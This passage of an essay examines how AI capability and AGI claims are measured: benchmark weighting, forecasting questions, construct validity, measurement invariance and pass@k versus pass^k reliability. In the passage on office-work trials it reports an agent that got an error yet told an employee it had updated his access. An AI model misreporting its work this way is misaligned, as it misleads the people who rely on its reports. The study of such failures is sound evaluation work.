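Equal weighting is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say they gave each domain ten points to reward breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. If each domain could count for anything between 5% and 15% of the total, GPT-5's score could range from 43.5%, with its five worst domains weighted most heavily, to 70.5%, with its five best weighted most heavily. Someone who reads "57%" as "a bit more than halfway to AGI" is relying on a weighting that nobody has shown to be right.

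Comparisons between systems can be much less sensitive to the choice of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. If two systems have different strengths, their ranking may depend on the weights, and it then reflects the judgment of whoever chose them as much as the systems' abilities.

### Batteries that settle a question once

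Some batteries have no total, and ask for a pass on every part. Forecasters use them because nobody can score a prediction about AGI without fixing in advance what counts as AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of a question on a forecasting platform, which has since renamed its subject "weakly general AI". It asks for one system that can do four things, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

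- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
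- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This rule excludes a bundle of four specialised programs, which could otherwise pass all four parts without any general ability.

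Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of a harder version of the question, again requires a unified system, but the tasks need only be possible for some humans. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, and average 90% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. The minimum for each subject is a sensible answer to the averaging problem, because it limits how far strengths can hide weaknesses without letting one poor score cancel all the others.

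Both questions were still open on Metaculus in 2026, with median forecasts of September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median for the weakly general system was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved up to January 2026, which has now passed.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had already met three of the four weaker criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires one system to meet all the criteria, and he cited three different models. The SAT claim has another problem if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that GPT-4 couldn't perceive images,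 because the system must read the exam from pictures of its pages.

Even if Mollick is right about all three, the passes are weaker evidence of general ability than the question's author presumably expected. In the Hendrycks battery, GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and four out of ten for mathematics. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but couldn't store a memory. School mathematics and pronoun puzzles were useful signs of general ability only while systems that could do them could usually do much else too. The limit on SAT exams in the training data was meant to keep that inference sound, but outsiders can rarely check what a developer trained on.

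The Turing test should stay useful longer, because a judge can change the questions when systems learn the old ones. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four parts because it is the only adversarial one. But by Mollick's count, AI systems passed it before the Atari game, though that depends on accepting GPT-4.5's result as equivalent to winning the prize.

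The remaining criterion, learning an old video game, shows a weakness of batteries that require a system to pass every test. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or when its developers credibly state that it can. If no developer trains a general system on the game, the question stays open even if such a system could learn it. A delay may therefore reflect developers' lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. Once a demonstration succeeds, the question closes permanently, and nobody has to show that the system can repeat the result.

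### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten "cognitive faculties" and comparing their results with those of a large sample of people who have done the same tasks. The framework has no pass mark or overall score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

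The two lists of ten divide the mind differently. Mathematics and general knowledge together make up a fifth of the points in the Hendrycks battery. In DeepMind's list, knowledge is part of memory, and mathematics is not a separate faculty. DeepMind treats social cognition as a full faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social abilities over several domains and give theory of mind two points. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as a domain, while DeepMind proposes recording it alongside every task because it depends partly on hardware. A system that talks well about facts but misjudges people and its own limits would probably look better under the Hendrycks scheme. Neither group claims that its list is the only correct one.

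The human standard differs as well. Hendrycks and colleagues define a "well-educated adult" as someone who has mastered everything tested, which they say is a higher standard than a college degree. Burnell and colleagues would instead recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would get the same instructions and tools as the systems, and each system's result on a faculty would be the percentage of them it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues also call for private test questions, independent auditing, and several task formats for each faculty.

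Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would beat the median on all ten. One person in 1,024 would if the faculties were unrelated, and one in 11 would if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. Most people would therefore fall below the median on at least one faculty, which the framework treats as a significant weakness in a machine.

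So far the framework has only profiles of three hypothetical systems, and no results from real ones. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are public and so may be in training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

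The two groups would also disagree about what to test. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind want to assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and often can't separate its parts. They admit that a better harness then makes a model seem more intelligent, much as a calculator might for a person. A note-taking tool might raise a system's memory score, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call the tool a contortion that hides the missing ability. Testing the whole system is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the product will remember last week's instructions, provided that the test uses the same tools as the product.

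### Reporting the profile with the total

Defenders of batteries can answer most of these complaints about averages and weights by proposing that testers publish the separate scores as well. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend this. They offer the total for convenience and warn that it could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. With the separate scores, readers can apply their own weights or ignore the total.

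This is a good answer to the objection about weighting, as long as the profile is detailed enough. The software firm that wants an AI system to keep accounts with nobody checking the entries has little use for a score in musical judgement, but it would want to know how often the system makes things up. In the Hendrycks battery, not making things up is worth four of the ten points for long-term memory retrieval, and GPT-5 got none of them. The firm would have to look at the scores inside that domain to find the problem, because GPT-5 still scored four out of ten by earning points for fluency, the ability to produce ideas and words quickly.

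Abilities that a battery omits are harder to deal with, because a profile shows only what someone tested. The Hendrycks battery leaves out physical skills, relies on examples in English and samples only some areas of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting it to other languages and trying other collections of tasks, and evaluators can add a domain when they find a gap. Evaluators also need to know which abilities matter for which jobs. Burnell and colleagues expect, for instance, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They therefore insist that anyone deploying a system also test it on the actual work, however good its profile looks.

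## The case that current tests do not measure the abilities they name

A developer can weight a battery sensibly, publish every separate score and still be wrong about what the tests measure. If the test called "reasoning" mostly measures something else, its score has the wrong label, and averaging the scores differently won't fix that. Critics of current AI testing think this happens often. They object to the names of abilities that people attach to the scores, though they mostly accept that the scores record what systems did and that benchmarks are useful.

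### No benchmark contains everything

The current debate largely begins with Raji, Bender and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall and reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors.

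Raji and colleagues think benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" wrongly treat a limited set of tasks as a measure of a general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's developers gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward file formats. The final set didn't explore pragmatics (how context affects what a sentence conveys) or properly test negation. ImageNet's photographs came mostly from a few Western countries, with 45% from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called a model's success on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

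A benchmark can be informative even though it is finite. Pollsters can learn a lot about forty million voters from a thousand of them, because they know who counts as a voter and can draw names at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can say what population GLUE's tasks represent. This is why Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would help. They would reserve benchmarks for well-defined practical jobs, as speech-recognition and translation researchers did in the 1980s. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as searching for failures with adversarial questions or removing parts of a system to see what changes.

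Their argument is strongest against tests that developers assembled from whatever was convenient. They would expect developers of a real test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. The Hendrycks battery is based on such a theory, which is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the theory describes human intelligence and may not fit machines.

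### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Two prominent examples can't show how common these problems are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords and a small language model to discard irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then screened the remaining 522 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

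About 22% of the benchmarks came with no definition of what they were supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions given to be contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Developers relied entirely on convenience sampling (using whatever data are easy to get) for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly for another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't easily tell whether one model is better than another or just scored higher by chance.

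These figures describe what developers wrote and did, and a benchmark without a definition may still measure something well. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The count of statistical tests is probably more reliable than the count of contested definitions, because spotting an error bar is easier than deciding whether experts agree on a term. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

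Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test developers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose representative questions. They should disclose the limits of any reused data, check for leaked questions, use statistics to compare models, and analyse models' errors. They should also explain why the test supports the claims they base on it.

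The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not, which makes scores hard to compare. Bean and colleagues would let a model answer with an expression such as "12 × 7 + 5" and have the scoring software calculate the result.

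### Two ways to miss the construct

A test has *construct underrepresentation* when it covers too little of the ability it is meant to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that many AI developers use as a benchmark, is an example. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. As Bean and colleagues point out, a model's score on these problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A model could do very well on the AIME and still make mistakes with the untidy numbers in an engineering problem.

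The opposite fault is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which something other than what the test is meant to measure raises or lowers the score. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased towards men or because it reasons badly, so its score can reflect poor reasoning as well as bias.

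In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found evidence that reasoning affects scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The BBQ accuracy ranking was more like the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than those on other bias benchmarks. A developer who improves a model's reasoning might therefore raise its BBQ accuracy without making it less biased. This matters because companies often report no other bias result with a new model.

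The comparison uses two old ideas from psychology. Tests of the same ability should rank test takers similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (*discriminant validity*). Benchmarks for "reasoning" and "knowledge" had poor discriminant validity, because their rankings often matched each other as closely as they matched those from benchmarks of their own kind. Desai and colleagues also compared scoring formats, such as multiple choice or having another language model judge the answers. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

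The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because people who reason well also tend to know more, and that doesn't invalidate tests of either ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general model quality. If large models beat small ones at everything, all the rankings will look alike. General quality doesn't as easily explain why the scoring format matters more than the subject. The method can also distinguish benchmarks that measure different things. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, and the two kinds of benchmark gave nearly opposite rankings.

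### A short program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. The program used keywords to identify the type of question and then applied a fixed rule. Asked for the number that follows 7, 10, 13, 16, it would check whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, and it had similar checks for other common patterns. For word-completion puzzles, it searched a list of about 25,000 words.

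The developers helped the program by rewriting most of the questions in a format it could read. When it couldn't take a question at all, such as one with pictures, they gave it the average score for random guessing. The program's overall average also depends heavily on which twelve tests they chose. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of them, and the program averaged about 106 on those but only about 78 on the other four, with scores as low as 59.

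Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a machine's IQ score like a person's. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), Dowe explained that the program was a student project intended to show that ordinary IQ tests are unsuitable for machines, not that the program was intelligent. Number-series questions are useful in an IQ test because people who are good at them also tend to do well on many other mental tasks, whereas the program could do almost nothing except continue a series.

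An IQ score also compares a person with a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that machines have no equivalent population. A programmer can write software that fails all the easy questions and answers all the hard ones. Asking how the average machine would do makes little sense, because the answer depends on which machines someone includes.

Language models can do far more than this program, and those that succeed at number series usually have many other abilities too. But researchers have to test models to find out which abilities go together. Clients generally expect a lawyer who has passed the bar exam not to invent court cases. Language models have also passed bar exams, but *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated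 by AI.

### When the same score means the same thing

Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's without first checking for *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if test takers with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Let *X* be the test result, *ξ* the ability, *g* the group and *F* the probability distribution of results. Invariance requires that, for every ability level *y* and every group,

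*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*).

A simple model of one test question shows what can go wrong. The score on question *i* is

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*,

where *α<sub>i</sub>* is a starting level, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random noise. Suppose the average score is 20 + 10*ξ* for people and 50 + 2*ξ* for language models (the numbers are invented). An average of 60 then indicates an ability of 4 in a person but 5 in a model. A ten-point improvement indicates one more unit of ability in a person but five more in a model. If the two groups had the same *λ<sub>i</sub>* but different starting levels, one could compare improvements but not the scores themselves.

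Researchers can't observe *ξ*, so they usually estimate the equations separately for each group and check whether they match. Another method looks for *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) notes that the best available measure of ability is often the score on the whole test. So if something raises a model's score equally on every question, comparing the model with people who have the same total score won't reveal it.

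Much of the evidence on people and language models comes from questionnaires. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave a personality test to three models in 2023. The models tended to agree with opposing statements, and their answers lacked the five-part structure that researchers find in people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), in which models answered surveys as imaginary people, reports a more mixed result. The models reproduced the human structure on a questionnaire about work performance, but on all four questionnaires a single general factor explained more of the pattern in their answers than it does in people's. This may be because a model told to play a hardworking person gives favourable answers to everything about work.

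These failures don't show that mathematics tests have the same problem, because a statement such as "I am talkative" has no correct answer. Studies of educational tests have asked the looser question of whether models respond to test questions as students do. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) examined 18 models and found none reliable enough to replace students when developers try out new questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order of difficulty, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests. These results aren't a formal test of invariance, but they give a reason for caution, because a student and a model who both score 70% may have got quite different questions right.

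Invariance can fail even when all the test takers are language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their counterparts in other languages. On a grade-school mathematics benchmark, an average of 48.3% of questions became significantly easier or harder relative to the rest of the test.

### A network of tested relations

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define new constructs that suit AI systems. Freiesleben would start with theories of human ability, because people told that a model can "reason" will take the word in its ordinary sense. He thinks a claim about such an ability needs what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a set of expected relations between constructs and observations.

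Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's causal account for language models because it requires reasoning to exist inside the model and to cause its scores. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but he thinks they are far from finding one for reasoning in general.

His procedure for building and testing a network has four steps, and his example is reasoning. Researchers first decide which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Here, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. They then build a test for each task and check that it agrees with other tests of the same task. Third, they combine these tests into a reasoning score and check whether, across many models, it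 correlates with other abilities as predicted. If it doesn't, they have to revise either the tests or the theory.

There is no rule for deciding whether to revise the benchmark or the theory. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmark would never discover that a theory about humans doesn't fit machines.

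It can also be hard to tell when the theory has failed. Freiesleben describes a model with very high reasoning and very low working memory as a mismatch between theory and data. But the theory predicts a correlation across test takers, which one uneven profile can't refute. In the Hendrycks battery, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on both reasoning and working memory, as the theory predicts, although two models are far too few to establish a correlation.

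Sühr and colleagues point out that even a strong correlation between benchmarks across many models may arise because the benchmarks all reflect how much computing power went into training. Larger models tend to improve at almost everything, so a prediction that two abilities are unrelated is more informative than a prediction that they are correlated. If reasoning and emotional intelligence did vary independently across models, that would be hard to explain by computing power alone.

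### Prediction without a theory

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a score may be useful before anyone agrees on what it measures. A firm that wants an AI system to keep its accounts needs to know whether systems with higher scores make fewer accounting mistakes, but it doesn't need a theory of reasoning. The critics largely accept this for specific jobs. Freiesleben, for example, says that anyone who uses reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should check that the scores correlate strongly with skill at that job.

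Image recognition provides some evidence for the reply. Sühr and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of ImageNet and another benchmark, CIFAR-10. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same, so researchers could use the benchmarks to choose the better model without a theory of vision. But other studies have found that scores on an original and a recreated test can be unrelated or inversely related. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which makes it risky to extend them to comparisons between models and people.

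In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some were related to behavior in the opposite direction from the one expected. These tests measure attitudes, so the result is weak evidence about tests of mathematics or bookkeeping, but the same kind of check would work for those.

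Suppose a firm gives forty AI systems a reasoning benchmark and then has each one keep the accounts of the same ten shops for a month. The firm decides in advance to measure each system's share of wrong entries. It works out how scores relate to errors for the first twenty systems, then uses that relation to predict the errors of the other twenty, which come from different developers. If the predictions are accurate, the firm has good evidence that the score will help it choose a system for this work.

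That wouldn't show that the benchmark measures reasoning. The score would also need to predict errors better than simpler measures do, such as the amount of computing used in training or the average score on other benchmarks. And it would need to predict success better on work that needs reasoning, such as tracing an unexplained discrepancy, than on work that mostly needs recall, such as stating the current tax rate.

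Comparing systems with people would also require giving human bookkeepers the same benchmark and the same accounts to keep. If people who scored 90% got 1% of entries wrong and systems with the same score got 3% wrong, the benchmark could still help the firm choose between systems. But the firm couldn't assume that a system that scored as well as a human bookkeeper would do the job as well.

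## Two meanings of having a capability: best result and dependable result

Two people can agree on what a test measures and on every result, and still disagree about what the system can do. Suppose an AI system makes ten attempts to break into a copy of a company's server and succeeds twice. The company's security officer says the system can break into the server, and wants the vulnerability fixed at once. A manager who had hoped to use the same system for routine security checks says it can't do the job, because it usually fails. The officer is judging the system by its best result, and the manager by the result she can depend on.

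### Who holds each view

On the best-result view, a system has a capability if it succeeds at least once under strong *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that bring out its best performance. This view suits risk assessment because one success may be enough to cause harm, and an attacker can ignore the failures. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin normally credit a model with a capability only if it succeeds reliably, but they allow that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern.

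Researchers also use the word this way outside work on dangerous capabilities. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, can reproduce the results of published research. It describes the remaining challenge as getting agents to consistently solve the problems they are already "capable" of solving, so an agent that is "capable" in this sense can still fail often.

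People who test systems for deployment often take the dependable-result view. A customer who wants a refund makes one request, and it doesn't help him that the system handled the same request correctly for someone else. *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, introduced pass^k for work that needs "reliability and consistency". It considers pass@k suitable for tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working answer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position on office work such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims.

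### What philosophers mean by an ability

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. *Abilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010; revised by Maier and Kikkert, 2025) describes the conditional analysis, a simple proposal that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a problem for this proposal, because she tried and failed but presumably can make such putts. In the opposite case, from Anthony Kenny, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in his life and can't repeat it. Kenny denies that he has the ability. Other philosophers would say that he has a *simple* ability, which anyone who does a thing must have had, but lacks an *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the outcome.

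Romy Jaster's "success view", set out in *Agents' Abilities* (2020), holds that abilities are in essence a matter of successful behaviour. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, someone has an ability to do something if, among the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it, the proportion in which they succeed reaches some threshold. By this standard, the golfer has the ability because they would sink most easy putts, while the darts player lacks it because they would miss nearly every throw. This is close to the manager's view of the security system, though most of the situations never happen and a test can only sample them.

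Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They don't assume that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition explains it better than the alternatives do. One way to check is to see whether the answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording. A model told to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right, but it isn't adding, because it also answers 57 to 24 + 34.

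This account takes something from both views. The evaluator may search for the conditions that suit the model best, as the security officer would, but one lucky success isn't enough. It also counts only the cases in which the model tries. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests to break into servers and succeeds at 18 of the other 20. Its success rate is 90% when it tries and 18% overall. The officer should worry about the 90%, since a cleverer prompt might get past the refusals, but the manager will get 18% unless somebody finds that prompt. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of requests, because its success rate on those may not hold for the others.

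A model that always refuses is a harder case for Harding and Sharadin's account. Keith Lehrer imagined a man so averse to red sweets that he could never choose one. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin see the same difficulty in a hypothetical model that would never attempt a harmful task, whatever the prompt. It seems to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. They can amend the account to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. An evaluator who has tried fifty prompts and been refused each time still doesn't know whether the model would refuse every prompt or whether another one would work.

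### Fair comparisons

Two systems may need different conditions to show what they can do, which makes them harder to compare. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), draws on research on infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In a test that needed no hand control, psychologists showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, apparently in surprise.

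Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that his vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone wants researchers to equate the constraints on people and machines when comparing them. They can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a task that suits it. For example, an image-recognition system often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually say anything. A fairer test might give people the list too. Matched conditions aren't always identical, and may even require different tasks.

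A comparison between a model and a person is also fairer when both get the same number of attempts. Comparing the model's best answer out of ten with the person's only answer favours the model. A firm choosing a product should instead test each system under the conditions in which its staff will use it, even if those conditions suit one system badly.

### One success rate, two scores

Suppose a system has probability *p* of succeeding at one particular task, and its attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

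pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the system breaks into the server 20% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, so an attacker with ten tries has an 89% chance of getting in at least once. At the same success rate, the manager who needs three successful checks in a row has a 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, chance of getting them. For an even chance of 20 successes in a row, a system needs a success rate of almost 97%.

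Evaluators have to estimate these scores from a limited number of attempts. If a system succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts at a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The second is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 20 attempts, only 4 of the 1,140 possible groups of three qualify, or 0.35%. Cubing the observed 20% gives 0.8%, which is a simpler estimate but on average too high, because a lucky set of attempts raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

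The estimates are also valid only if earlier attempts don't affect later ones. A break-in might set off an alarm or leave the server easier to enter, so testers have to restore it after each attempt.

### Why an average success rate isn't enough

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into these formulas gives the wrong answer unless all the tasks are equally hard for the system. One system might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest, while another has a 50% chance at every task. Both average 50%. Over ten attempts per task, the first scores 50% on both pass@10 and pass^10, while the second scores 99.9% on pass@10 and 0.1% on pass^10. Evaluators therefore have to calculate each score separately for every task and then average the results, as *τ-bench* does.

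In *CORE-Bench*, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 22.22% of the time on the hardest version of the tasks, and it succeeded three times out of three on 8.89% of them. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 1.1% (22.22% cubed), so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

In a larger example, Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, with a fresh copy of the records for every attempt. The table sorts the tasks by how often three of the models succeeded.

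| Model | Average success rate | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Kimi-K3 managed 94% of the tasks at least once and only 13% every time, against 71% and 46% for Astra. Kimi-K3 comes first of all 18 models by best result, and Claude Opus 5 comes first by dependable result. (Li and colleagues put Kimi-K3's pass^20 somewhat higher, at 17.6%. They raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 counts for 36% instead of nothing.)

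Even an average that measures dependability, such as pass^k, can hide changes that matter to users. After an update, a system might become dependable at 20 tasks and stop being dependable at 20 others, leaving pass^k the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task to detect such losses.

### When the best result is luck or someone else's work

As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any task that a system has any chance of completing. A program that types random four-digit codes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a lock on each try, and about a 63% chance over 10,000 tries. The program doesn't know the code, but if the lock allows unlimited tries, its owner should still replace it. If the lock freezes after three wrong codes, the program's chance falls to 0.03% and it poses little threat. Anyone who defines capability by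 the best result therefore needs to say how many attempts the real situation allows, and should check how well random guessing does with the same number.

A best result may also depend on help from the person who picks it out. If a system gives ten answers to a legal question and each has a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one is right. A client who can't tell which answers are right and picks one at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a right one. Someone trying to break into a server doesn't have this problem, because they can see whether an attempt got them in. The best-result view is therefore most convincing where successes are easy to recognise, as they are in programming with good automatic tests and in many attacks.

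Success in office work can be hard to recognise because failed attempts can look successful. In one of Li and colleagues' trials, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The agent tried to grant it, received an error message, and told him that it had updated his access. In 67% of failed attempts across 12 models, the agent tried to change the records and ended without asking a question, and the last tool response contained no error. If a checker accepted all of these attempts along with every real success, only about 44% of the attempts it accepted would be successes, compared with 34% of all attempts.

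Failed attempts can do damage too. Li and colleagues found unintended extra changes to the records in 43% of failures. They could discard the spoiled test records and start again, but a hotel can't so easily undo cancelling the wrong guest's room. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore includes failed attempts, recovery and human review in the cost of each success.

### How often is often enough, and where?

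The dependable-result view needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every job. A mathematician who solves one open problem in five is extraordinary, but a pilot who misses one landing in a hundred shouldn't be flying. The threshold depends on how much harm a failure does and how well the alternatives perform, and the test measures neither. Evaluators can also make a system look dependable or hopeless by their choice of *k*, the number of attempts that must all succeed. A system with a 95% success rate has a pass^3 of 86% and a pass^20 of 36%.

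The dependable-result view also requires an agreed range of situations. The encyclopedia distinguishes *global* abilities, which someone can exercise in many circumstances, from *local* ones. A tennis player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind has a local ability. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of its attempts at the retail tasks but only 41% at IT support for a bank's staff. Whether it is dependable at "office work" depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator includes.

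### What a capability claim has to state

The officer and the manager could stop arguing about the word "can" if the evaluator reported the conditions, the number of attempts and the success rate instead of just a pass. The report might read: "The system got into the server in 2 of 10 attempts, each on a freshly restored copy, with an hour per attempt, standard hacking tools and a prompt that two specialists had refined for a week." *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* would also have the evaluator record the versions, the memory available to the system, the method of checking and the points where a person stepped in.

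The officer can use this to work out the danger from an attacker who gets ten tries, and the manager can see that the result came from a prompt her staff may not be able to write. The number of attempts also shows how uncertain the 20% figure is. With two successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. An attacker with ten tries would therefore have a chance of between about 22% and almost 100% of getting in at least once.

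## What Turing test experiments have found

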